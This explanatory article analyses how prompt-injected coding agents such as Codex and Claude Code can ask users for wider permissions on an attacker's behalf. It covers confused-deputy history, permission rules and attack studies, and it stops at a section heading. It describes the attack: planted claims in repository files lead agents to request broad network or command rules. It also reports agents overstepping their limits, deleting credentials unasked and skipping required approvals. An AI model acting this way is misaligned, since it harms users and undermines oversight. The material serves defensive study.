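# Prompt-injected AI agents that ask users for wider permissions on an attacker's behalf

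## Agents, permissions and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model with software that carries out the model's chosen actions, such as running commands, editing files or opening web pages. Many agents begin a task with restricted access and can ask the user for more. An agent that has read an attacker's text may ask for access that serves the attacker, and may give a plausible reason. If the user agrees, the agent can act on the attacker's aim under a permission that the user validly granted. This attack combines two older computer security problems: prompt injection, in which text that a model reads changes what the model does, and the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

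In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a user downloads a reporting project from a public repository and asks a coding agent to get it running. The agent can read and edit the project folder but cannot reach the network. One of the files is a set-up note in which a stranger has written that the reports need sample data from a certain web address. The agent tries the download, which fails, and then asks the user for lasting network access "to fetch the sample data". The user wants the reports, so they agree. The project runs without the data. The agent asked for access because of the stranger's note, and it keeps that access after the download.

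### What an agent consists of

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request with other text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The software executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message for the user instead of another call.

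The software around the model is the agent harness. In the glossary for its own coding agent, Anthropic describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness, which supplies file access, command execution, the agent loop and permission gating. A model on its own can only produce text. It cannot open a network connection, and the harness controls whether a tool call runs. In Claude Code, the user or an administrator can write permission rules that match a tool's name and the pattern of its arguments. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Once an allow rule is in place, the harness runs every later action that matches it without asking the user.

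A sandbox is a separate layer, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands an agent runs. It limits which folders those commands can touch and whether they can reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default, and on a local machine the sandbox typically confines it to the current workspace. Under OpenAI's "on-request" setting, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

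In the reporting case, the sandbox blocked the download as intended, which gave the agent a reason to ask the user for wider permissions.

### One stream of text

The harness tracks permissions in ordinary code, but nothing comparable tracks authority inside the prompt. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing priority), but Bolin describes the role as an indication of how much weight the content should have, which doesn't prevent the model from following lower-priority content. The contents of a file go into the same prompt as the user's request. Each new prompt in the loop includes all of the previous one, so the file's text stays in front of the model while it composes later calls, at least until the harness condenses the conversation to save space. The prompt also includes a developer message about the sandbox and when to ask the user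 for permission, so the model receives the rules for asking and the stranger's note in the file as parts of one sequence.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a careless application passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark off the data, or scan for attacks, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying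 technology lacks. David C concludes that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection, though this is a judgement about the technology rather than a proof.

Untrusted content is text that neither the user nor the developer wrote or vouched for, such as web pages, emails, repository files and tool output. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker changes what an agent does by planting text in untrusted content. It is indirect because the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text where the agent will read it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who uses a hidden line in a CV to tell the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

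The set-up note in the reporting case makes a false statement about what the project needs but gives the agent no orders. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines the attack as instructions placed in external content, which on a strict reading would exclude the note. *Conflux* (2026), a paper on privilege escalation in agents, has a wider definition that plainly covers it. That definition includes any input that causes the model "to let data select a tool, branch, recipient, or plan step". However, useful agents also routinely let data select the next step. A developer who asks an agent to install a program expects it to read the installation guide and follow it, so the wording alone does not always distinguish an attack from honest documentation. The wider definition is still the better one for permission requests. OpenAI's own experience supports it, since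 the company reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than simple attempts to override the prompt.

### Hardy's compiler

The idea of the confused deputy is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he described as a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

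Tymshare kept a compiler, (SYSX)FORT, in the directory SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in the file (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

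Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but nobody had thought of that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access there. Checking only for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct until somebody added the license. The operating system's rules for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down they took fourteen boolean operators.

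The problem, Hardy wrote, was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources". Some of its authority came from the user who ran it and the rest from its license, and it had no way to specify which it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass it as the output file.

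Later writers on access control called this weakness ambient authority, a term Hardy did not use in the article. A program uses ambient authority when it can perform a permitted action just by naming an object and an operation. The compiler named (SYSX)BILL, and the operating system checked the compiler's standing permission. The request did not show who had chosen the name. A coding agent inside its sandbox is in much the same position, because a command from the model runs with whatever access the session has, regardless of which text prompted it.

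### The authority the agent does not have

Hardy's story has a compact formal version in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems. Write Priv(X) for the set of privileges that X holds, and (o, r) for the right r over the object o. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U and a deputy D such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
3. U sends D a request
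4. D executes (o, r) as a consequence of that request

At Tymshare, U was the person who ran the compiler, D was the compiler, o was the billing file and r was the right to write to that file.

In this case, U is the stranger who wrote the set-up note and D is the coding agent. The stranger has no access to the user's network connection, so the first condition holds. The second fails because the agent has no network access either. The third holds only loosely, since the stranger left a file rather than sending anything. A classical confused deputy misuses a power it already has, but this agent must first get network access from the user, the only person who can grant it. Once the user approves, Priv(D) includes the network and the second condition holds. The agent's next connection to the stranger's server then satisfies the fourth.

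*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of authorisation in multi-agent systems, draws this distinction in its list of threats. Its confused deputy is an authorised agent that injected content steers towards the attacker's goal. It lists prompt-injection privilege escalation separately, as injected content that leads an agent to acquire or exercise permissions beyond what its task requires, for instance by requesting a broader scope (set of permitted actions). The reporting case begins as privilege escalation and ends as a confused deputy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a single category, treating prompt injection as a confused-deputy variant in which untrusted content borrows the human's authority. "Borrows" describes the compiler well, but it fits less well when the human has seen and approved a request.

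The user's approval changes what a technical check can catch. Tymshare's operating system allowed a write it should have refused. With a prompt-injected agent, the sandbox refuses, the harness asks the user to widen the agent's access, and the user, who has every right to do so, agrees. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two records in view at every tool call. A delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph shows where content came from. After the approval, the delegation graph shows a valid line of authority from the user to the agent. The attacker appears only in the provenance graph, so if the harness doesn't keep one, there is no record that untrusted content shaped the request.

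Hardy's remedy, capabilities, also helps less here. A capability that only allows access to one server would limit the damage compared with open network access, but the user would still be granting it for a server the attacker chose. In a sense, the user has become the deputy, using legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

### Permission re-delegation between phone apps

A closer precedent comes from smartphones, where permissions already depended on the user's consent. Traditional operating systems gave a program all the rights of the person who ran it, while Android gave each app only the permissions the user had approved. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) showed how an app could get around this limit through another app. An app that holds a permission exposes an interface to other apps. When an app without the permission calls that interface,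 the first app makes the privileged call, and the system allows it because the first app has the permission. The paper classed this as a special case of the confused deputy in which the authority comes from the user's permission.

Felt and colleagues gave Android's Settings app as an example. Its buttons sent an internal message that switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on or off, but the app accepted the same message from any other app, so one with no permissions could turn on GPS tracking. They surveyed 872 apps and found that 320 of them, or 37%, had both sensitive permissions and an interface open to other apps. This left those apps exposed, though not all of them necessarily had a flaw. Of the 16 system apps that came with the phone, they built working attacks on five, using 15 vulnerabilities, and they thought their search tool had probably missed some.

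Their defence, IPC Inspection (IPC is inter-process communication, the passing of messages between programs), cuts the deputy down to the level of whoever contacts it. If app R sends a message to app D at time t, then D keeps only the permissions that both of them had:

P_t(D) = P_{t−1}(D) ∩ P_{t−1}(R)

David C relays a similar rule for language models from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges.

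The parallel with re-delegation does not extend to an agent asking the user for wider permissions. Re-delegation, by definition, happens "without user involvement", and the deputy holds the permission before the attack begins. IPC Inspection can reduce an app's permissions but can never raise them above what the user first granted. Android users at the time approved permissions at installation, and a strict install-time system gives an app no way to request new ones while it runs. Agents use the other arrangement that Felt and colleagues describe, found in browsers and on the iPhone, where the system asks at the time of use and the grant may last for one action, for a period or permanently. For such systems they suggested a prompt that names both the requester (R) and the deputy (D), such as "Allow R and D to send text messages?" A harness can name the agent as D but has nothing to name as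 R, because a paragraph in a file is not an app with an identity and a list of permissions.

Another difference is that a malicious app calls its deputy, whereas an agent fetches the attacker's text itself when it reads a file. Felt and colleagues considered attacks in which a privileged app queries an unprivileged one and receives a malicious value, but they deliberately left this route open because closing it would have broken legitimate apps. Beer Cloud, for example, used a barcode scanner to identify a beer and then looked for nearby bars that served it. It would have lost access to the user's location as soon as the scanner replied. Felt and colleagues also judged attacks through replies to be uncommon, which was reasonable for phone apps in 2011. An agent, however, does little except act on replies, and one that gave up its privileges after reading any untrusted file would probably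 fail at most of the work people want from it.

They also ran into a problem that applies directly to agents. If a deputy serves several requesters and can ask for new permissions while running, "it would not be clear which requester is responsible for the permission prompt". They solved this by starting a separate copy of the app for each requester, so that every permission prompt could be traced to one requester. An ordinary agent session has no such separation. The model writes its request for network access from a single context that contains the user's request, the project's code and the stranger's note.

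## How an agent asks for more access, and who writes the request

In a permission request, an agent in the middle of a task asks for access it does not yet have. OpenAI's Codex glossary describes it as "Codex asking to allow a restricted action". The model and the harness handle different parts of the request, which matters because a stranger's text can influence the model but not the harness's code.

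A request has four parts. The action is the command or tool call the agent is trying to run now. The scope is the set of actions the permission would allow, which can be far larger than that one action. The duration is how long the permission lasts, and the rationale is the reason shown to the user.

### From a failed download to a question

In the reporting case, the download command fails inside the sandbox, and the error goes back into the prompt. According to *How do permissions work in Codex?*, an unofficial explanation of the source code, the model then decides whether to ask to run the command outside the sandbox. Its instructions tell it to ask when a command needs the network, writes to an unusual place or fails because of the sandbox. An agent that asks for network access after the failed download is therefore doing what its developers intended.

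An agent asks for more access through a tool call. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* prints the schema of the default shell tool, which lists the fields the model can fill in. The model writes the command and, if the command has to run without sandbox restrictions, sets a flag called `with_escalated_permissions`. It then also fills in a `justification` field, described in the schema as a "1-sentence explanation of why we want to run this command". The field accepts any text, and nothing in the schema ensures that the sentence matches what the command does or reflects where the model got the idea. Cunningham, in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a note on a change to the Codex code, calls the justification "agent-authored".

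The harness then shows an approval dialog, where the user accepts or refuses the request. In the reporting case, the model's justification would be "to fetch the sample data".

Claude Code has a similar dialog. The example in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and four answers to choose from. The model wrote the command and most likely the description. The harness supplied the notice and the answers.

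Codex can also ask for approval when no command has been blocked. It can ask before it calls a connector, a link to an outside service, if the tool's description lists side effects. OpenAI says it always asks if the description marks the tool as destructive. In these cases, the tool's provider writes the label that triggers the request. Users can tell Codex to reject some categories of request automatically and keep asking about the rest.

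### Who writes the scope

If the user approves only the download, the permission covers that one action. Harnesses also offer to store a reusable allow rule that permits later matching actions, and somebody has to decide which actions count as a match.

In Codex, the model can draft its own request for wider access. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that, under the default settings, Codex "may propose a `prefix_rule` for you during escalation requests". A prefix rule specifies the words a command must begin with (the pattern) and whether Codex runs matching commands outside the sandbox without asking, asks each time, or blocks them. For example, the pattern `gh pr view` matches every command that begins with those three words. The model has instructions to draft a pattern that will cover similar requests later. OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it. That is sensible,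 but in the reporting case the user is checking a scope drafted by the model that has just read the stranger's note.

Claude Code's harness builds the permission rule itself. In Anthropic's example, the second answer is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. If the user approves several commands joined together, the harness saves a separate rule for each one that needed approval, up to five. It offers a lasting option only when the dialog can show everything that option would allow. The model has no field where it can argue for a wider rule, but it chooses the command from which the harness derives the rule, so an attacker who influences that choice indirectly influences the rule's scope.

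The harness also determines which durations the user can choose from when granting permission. In Codex, the model has some influence too, because when it proposes a rule, the user is offered a lasting permission even though only one command needed a decision.

The user writes very little. Claude Code lets people add a comment to a plain yes or no, but not to answers that save a rule or last for the session. If the user approves with a comment, the harness runs the action first and then passes the comment to the model. The comment may change what the model tries next, but it doesn't change what the harness allows. A user who wants to allow network access "for the sample data only" therefore can't set that condition by typing it into the dialog. They can write a narrower rule by hand, but they have to stop work and know the rule syntax.

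### The approval-free set

A small formal model shows what an approval changes. Let S be the set of actions that the sandbox allows, and let P be the set of stored allow rules. For a rule π, let ⟦π⟧ be the set of all actions that match it. The actions that can run without a question are then

A(P) = S ∪ ⋃_{π ∈ P} ⟦π⟧

When the model proposes an action a, the harness checks whether a ∈ A(P). If so, the action runs. If not, the harness asks the user. A one-time approval lets a run and leaves P as it was. If the user approves a rule π instead, the harness adds it to P, and the approval-free set grows:

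A(P ∪ {π}) = A(P) ∪ ⟦π⟧

From then on, the harness allows any action in ⟦π⟧, because it checks only whether the action belongs to that set. The rationale that persuaded the user to accept π does not appear in either formula, so the harness cannot detect when a later action serves some other purpose.

In the reporting case, S contains edits to the project folder but no network connections. Suppose the user accepts a rule whose pattern π is just the name of the download program. The dialog showed one address, but ⟦π⟧ contains every later use of that program with any address, including uses that send data out. In Codex, an allow rule also takes the matching command out of the sandbox, so a user who agreed to a network connection has also lifted the sandbox's limits on files for that command.

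Real harnesses also have rules that block an action or ask the user first, which the simple formula leaves out. Let R be the set of actions that match these rules. The harness removes R from the approval-free set, so a new allow rule adds only ⟦π⟧ \ R, the part of ⟦π⟧ outside R. Codex applies the most restrictive decision when several rules match, and Claude Code checks allow rules last, which has the same effect. A blocking rule that an administrator wrote beforehand therefore still applies, whatever the user approves during a task.

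S is also adjustable. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile in which Codex can write to the project, cannot read files that match a pattern for secrets, and can connect only to listed web domains. With a profile like that, fewer legitimate actions fall outside S, so the agent has less reason to ask for more access.

### What a rule matches

The harness decides whether a rule covers a command largely from the command's text, so OpenAI and Anthropic have had to define what counts as one command. Codex splits simple chains and checks each part, so a rule that allows `git add` does not also allow a deletion that the model joins to it. If the chain contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex checks the whole script as a single shell call instead of splitting it. Claude Code also splits joined commands, and it ignores certain harmless wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit.

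These measures stop an unapproved command from running under cover of an approved one, but they don't show what the approved command will do. Anthropic warns about `devbox run *`, a rule for a tool that runs other commands inside a development environment. The rule matches whatever comes after `run`, including a command that deletes the current folder. Even `npm test *` allows whatever the project's files define as the test, and a coding agent can usually edit those files.

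Patterns can also be too narrow. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to restrict the download tool `curl` to GitHub addresses. It fails to match if the options come before the address, or if a short link redirects to GitHub. If an allow rule fails to match, the user gets an unnecessary question, but a rule meant to block a command or ask about it can miss the same command worded differently. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold regardless of wording.

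### Four kinds of grant

The permissions that a user can give differ mainly in what they cover and how long they last.

| Grant | What can then proceed | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time approval | The action in the dialog | When the action finishes | A plain "Yes" in Claude Code |
| Session approval | Later actions of the approved kind | When the session ends | File edits in Claude Code |
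| Reusable rule | Every action that matches the pattern | When someone removes the rule | `npm test *` in Claude Code, or a prefix rule in Codex |
| Account or connector scope | Every operation that the outside service accepts under that scope | When the service stops accepting the access | `files:write` on a connected service |

Only a one-time approval doesn't expand the set of actions an agent can take without approval. It can still lead to permanent harm, since nobody can recall data once it has left the machine, but a second harmful action needs a second request. A session approval works like a rule that the harness deletes when the session ends. The longer the session, the less protection the deletion gives, and coding agents can work for hours.

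Where a reusable rule applies depends on where the harness stores it. Claude Code saves a permanent command approval in a settings file at the root of the repository, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex saves the rule in the user's home folder, in `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`. Codex reads that file when it starts, so a rule the user accepts while working on the stranger's reporting project would also apply in their other projects. OpenAI describes the rules feature as experimental.

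Codex loads rules from a project folder only if the user has marked the project's configuration as trusted, so a stranger cannot add an allow rule just by including one in a published repository. Its default sandbox also keeps the configuration folder read-only, so an agent inside the sandbox cannot write a rule there. A permission request gets around both protections because the user's acceptance is a legitimate way to add a rule.

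Reusable rules can be reasonable. OpenAI says in its account of running Codex safely that it allows common harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval, so that its engineers can do ordinary work quickly. The first commands in its example rules view or list pull requests (proposed changes to a project). A person can write such rules before any task begins. A rule that a user accepts during a task may have the same syntax, but by then the agent may have read untrusted content.

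In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic says that when a session enters this mode, Claude Code suspends stored allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one covering every shell command or every use of Python, but keeps narrow rules in force. The broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode, so a person working in manual mode has less protection against an overly broad rule they once accepted.

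### Scopes on outside accounts

An agent that works with mail, documents or a code-hosting service needs permission from that service as well as from the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under its current specification, the client, which is the software on the agent's side, presents the tool's server with an access token that carries scopes such as `files:read` (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). Authorisation is optional in MCP, and this part of the specification covers only servers that the client reaches over HTTP.

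If the token does not cover an operation, the specification describes a "step-up" procedure:

1. The server refuses the call and lists the scopes that the operation needs. It may add a short explanation, such as "File write permission required for this operation".
2. The client combines those scopes with the ones it requested before.
3. The client sends the user to an authorisation server, usually in a browser, to approve the combined set.
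4. The client receives a new token and tries the operation again.

If T is the set of scopes the client requested earlier and C is the set in the server's refusal, the client now requests T ∪ C. The requested set grows the same way A(P) does when the user accepts a rule.

Unlike with a Codex request, the server names the missing scopes, the client merges them, and the authorisation server presents the result to the user. The model makes only the tool call that the server refused. Injected text can therefore lead the model to attempt an operation that needs more access, but the model has no field for entering the scope or the reason. The user has to trust the server instead, since the client must treat the server's list of scopes as authoritative for the operation. A server may accept only tokens issued for its own use, which somewhat limits the damage a dishonest list can do.

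Merging preserves the access that earlier operations relied on, since a server may name only the scopes for the current operation and a new token with those alone would lose the rest. But it also makes access accumulate over time. The formal step merges in scopes that the client previously *requested*, although the stated aim is to preserve those the user *granted*. Read literally, the step would bring back a scope that the user had declined.

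A scope is also coarser than most command rules. `files:write` does not specify which files, or what the agent may write in them. In an example from WorkOS, a company that sells login and authorisation software, a user grants an `admin:write` scope when connecting a server, and three hours later the agent calls a tool that deletes the production database. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the request proceeds. WorkOS points out that the step-up procedure deals only with missing scopes, and that MCP gives the server no standard way to require fresh confirmation from a person.

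The harness might still stop such a call. For instance, Codex would ask for approval if the tool's description marked it as destructive. But the harness's permission rules are separate from the token's scope, so a user who deletes a rule does not withdraw the scope. The two may also belong to different organisations. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that the authorisation relationships in MCP can span several systems, services and organisational boundaries.

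### Frequent prompts or automatic review

The products covered so far are two of many possible designs. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence what an agent may do. Eight came from peer-reviewed publications, twelve came from preprints, and one was an open-source system without a paper. They classified each system by how the user states a policy, how the system turns that statement into an internal policy, and how it enforces that policy.

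Three aims recurred in the proposals. Twelve systems tried to reduce the work of specifying permissions, for example by accepting ordinary language or predicting a policy from the user's request. Eleven gave their policies a formal basis, such as typed rules or labels that track information flow. Twelve enforced their policies deterministically, which in the survey means through ordinary code or a decision by the user, with no language model judging compliance. No system fully achieved all three aims, but Michael and Roesner think a system could, since several already combine two.

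The proposals were also weak on revocation. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Most of the proposals describe how rules enter P but give users no clear way to remove them.

Michael and Roesner then tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The agents tended towards two extremes. Four of the five at least sometimes relied on asking the user frequent questions, an approach only three of the 21 proposals used. The usual alternative was automatic review by a model, which users could barely see or control.

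ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, they could not set permissions at all, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. Codex had an automatic reviewer that was off by default and easy to turn off again. A user who turned it on had to accept it for every tool in the session.

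The clearest example of hidden review was in the Claude chatbot. Users could set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the call included `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The log is better evidence than this explanation, since a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong. The researchers found no way to stop Claude from skipping approval except by revoking access to the tool.

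Once a user had given Claude Cowork permission to read or delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw it inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it for as long as the session stayed in the history, and could use it again if the user reopened the session.

These walkthroughs describe particular runs, and the products may behave differently in others. Michael and Roesner treated all five agents as closed source and could not inspect their internal policies, although OpenAI publishes the code for the command-line version of Codex. The products also change quickly. Claude Code, which the survey mentions only in passing, now starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default, so its users see the approval dialog mainly when they choose manual mode or have written a rule that makes it ask first.

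The survey's classification has a gap for requests that an attacker has influenced. It ranks the ways of deriving a policy by how much control they give the user. In the top category, "exact", the system enforces the policy the user specified. A Codex prefix rule seems to belong there because Codex enforces the rule just as the user accepted it, but the model may have written the whole rule after reading a file from an untrusted source.

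## How untrusted content shapes the request and its reason

An agent can ask for access on an attacker's behalf without lying. In the reporting case, the agent gave its reason as "to fetch the sample data", which was what it was trying to do. The false claim was in the stranger's note, which the user may never read.

Checking the agent's honesty would reveal nothing, because its stated reason matches the command, and both match what it has read about the task. Even an agent that could reliably separate instructions from data would have trouble, because the note contains no instruction.

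### Invented needs, excessive scopes and misdescribed actions

When the need is invented, the task doesn't require the access at all. The reporting project runs without the sample data, but nothing in the request shows this, so somebody has to know what the project requires or test it.

A request has an excessive scope when the need is real but the permission goes far beyond it. Suppose the project did require one file from one address. A one-time approval would be enough, but the agent might propose a reusable rule that covers every use of the download program. This can happen without an attacker, because Codex's instructions tell the model to draft rules that cover similar future requests.

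When an action is misdescribed, the request is wrong about what the agent is about to do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how people approve agents' actions, treats as a separate research question whether a trusted display of the action helps when the agent lies about it. The agent may also misdescribe an action by mistake, for example by saying that a command runs the tests when an attacker has changed what the project's test command does. Comparing the description with the action's real effects would expose a misdescribed action but not an invented need.

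### Counting the excess

The reporting case combines an invented need with an excessive scope, and a small calculation separates them. Imagine that the user's machine can perform exactly 20 network operations, such as downloading the sample data, uploading a file or contacting some other server. The sandbox allows none of them. Let N be the set of operations that the task needs. The excess is everything in ⟦π⟧, the set of actions that match the requested rule, beyond that need:

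E = ⟦π⟧ \ N

If the note were true and the project needed the download, N would contain one operation. The rule covers 20, so 19 would be excess, whereas a rule for that download alone would have no excess. In fact the project runs without the data, so N is empty and all 20 operations are excess. The false note accounts for only one of them. The other 19 are excess because the rule covers more than the download, whether or not the note is true.

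A simple count treats every operation alike, although uploading the user's private files would do far more harm than fetching an unwanted table. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, use a finer measure. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code dynamically, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. For a whole run τ of a task x, they take the highest score of each kind, z_τ, and subtract the level that is sufficient for the task, z_req(x):

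Δ(τ, x) = max(z_τ − z_req(x), 0)

The calculation treats each kind of authority separately and replaces negative results with zero, so restraint of one kind can't cancel excess of another. The measure covers what an agent attempts or does during a run. For a stored permission, it would miss anything the rule allows that the agent has not yet tried, so the toy example counts all of ⟦π⟧.

Both calculations depend on knowing what the task needs. Tu and Tu assigned each task a reviewed level of sufficient authority beforehand, so nothing the agent read could change it. Ordinary users have no such list. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on limiting the privileges of agents' add-on skills, calls an action over-privileged if it falls outside the authority that the user's prompt conveys or is unnecessary for the task. A request to get a project running arguably conveys authority to fetch whatever the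 project needs. Fetching something is then over-privileged only if the project doesn't need it, and in the reporting case the attacker wrote the evidence that it did.

Fixing N at the start would also block legitimate work. The authority a task requires may change as the work reveals new subgoals (*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 2026). For example, a developer often learns that a program needs a certain library only when the program fails to start. The agent therefore has to revise its estimate of N as it reads, and in the reporting case the note raises that estimate from nothing to one download.

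### Tests on Codex and Claude Code

In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four agent configurations on 25 cases each, using simulated workstations with fake credentials. The user's request was routine, and the attacker's goal was to read, send out, delete, download or change something that was not part of the task. In 58 of the 100 cases, the agent asked for permissions wide enough for the attacker's goal, while no agent did so in the unmodified tasks. When the researchers assumed the user had approved, the agents reached the attacker's goal in 47 of those 58 cases without a further prompt.

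| Agent and model | Requests wide enough for the goal (of 25) | The same, when planted text openly asked for the permission (of 25) | Goals reached after assumed approval | Goals reached using the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
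| Total | 58 | 32 | 47 | 33 |

The researchers' software revised each project repeatedly and tested it on a copy of the target agent, so the 58% measures how often a persistent attacker with access to the same agent eventually succeeded. It does not measure the chance that a user will meet such a request in a hostile project.

No users took part, so the study did not measure how many people would have accepted these requests. A language model judged whether each permission was sufficient for the goal. The evidence for the 47 completed goals is stronger because the researchers checked the resulting system state. Only 33 of the 47 completions used the newly acquired rule. In the other 14, the agent used access it had by other means, so these cases don't show that the new permission helped. No completion by Claude Sonnet 5 used the new rule.

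The unmodified tasks produced no sufficiently wide requests, but they also lacked the obstacles that the researchers had added to the others. The comparison therefore shows that the changes caused the requests. It doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that agents never propose such permissions on their own, because it doesn't measure how often a benign project with a missing component would lead to an equally wide rule. Testing such projects would better show whether hostile content makes requests wider than ordinary difficulties do.

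Yang and colleagues also measured scope, using a method similar to the toy calculation. They wrote 20 test cases for each type of goal and used a model to judge how many the acquired rules would permit. The average was 56.9%. The rules covered 9 of the 20 in an example that involved downloading sample data, and all 20 in one about deleting a file. The toy rule is therefore at the wide end of what they observed.

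Explicit orders usually worked less well than changes to the task. Text that explicitly asked for the permission led agents to request wide enough access in 32 cases, 18 of them with a single model. Once the permission was in place, an explicit order to carry out the attacker's goal succeeded in only 1 of 58 eligible cases. Models have evidently become better at ignoring commands from untrusted sources, but they still have to respond to what a project appears to need.

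### Overreach without an attacker

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials of harmless tasks on four coding agents. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something or read something sensitive without authorisation from the user's prompt. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials.

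In a small set of 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 was overeager in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't explicitly state what the user had consented to, and in none when it did. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set where the researchers also varied other features, so the 17.1% figure probably applies to situations that are unusually sensitive to wording.

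These trials ran with the permission gate off, so they measured the agents' actions, not their permission requests. With the gate on, some of these actions would have triggered a request. Others would have run without one, since an ordinary sandbox lets an agent delete files inside the project folder.

The framework, meaning the software around the model, affected overeager behaviour more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that tended to ask before continuing. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, recorded overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs and again found more variation between frameworks than between models. This time, however, the highest rate, 57.2%, came from OpenHands with the model GLM-5. The follow-up used partly different models, steered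 its trials towards scenarios that had already triggered overreach, and added small nudges to the prompts and files. Its rates are not estimates for everyday use, and the reversal leaves it unclear which frameworks are safest.

Models seem more likely to choose tools with more privilege than they need after narrower tools fail. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a choice of six tools in each of 544 simulated scenarios. All six tools could do the job, but three had more privilege than it required. Six of the models used an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The researchers also made the narrower tools fail temporarily, for reasons unrelated to privilege. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool in 5 scenarios without trying a narrower one, in 13 after trying one, and in 35 after trying two, although a third narrower tool was still available.

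The reporting case also starts with a failure, when the sandbox blocks the download. After that, a model may already tend to ask for broader access than it needs, so the attacker only has to create a situation in which it asks. The resulting request could be identical to one prompted by an honest project, so the user could not tell from its wording whether an attacker was involved.

### Whether training can prevent the request

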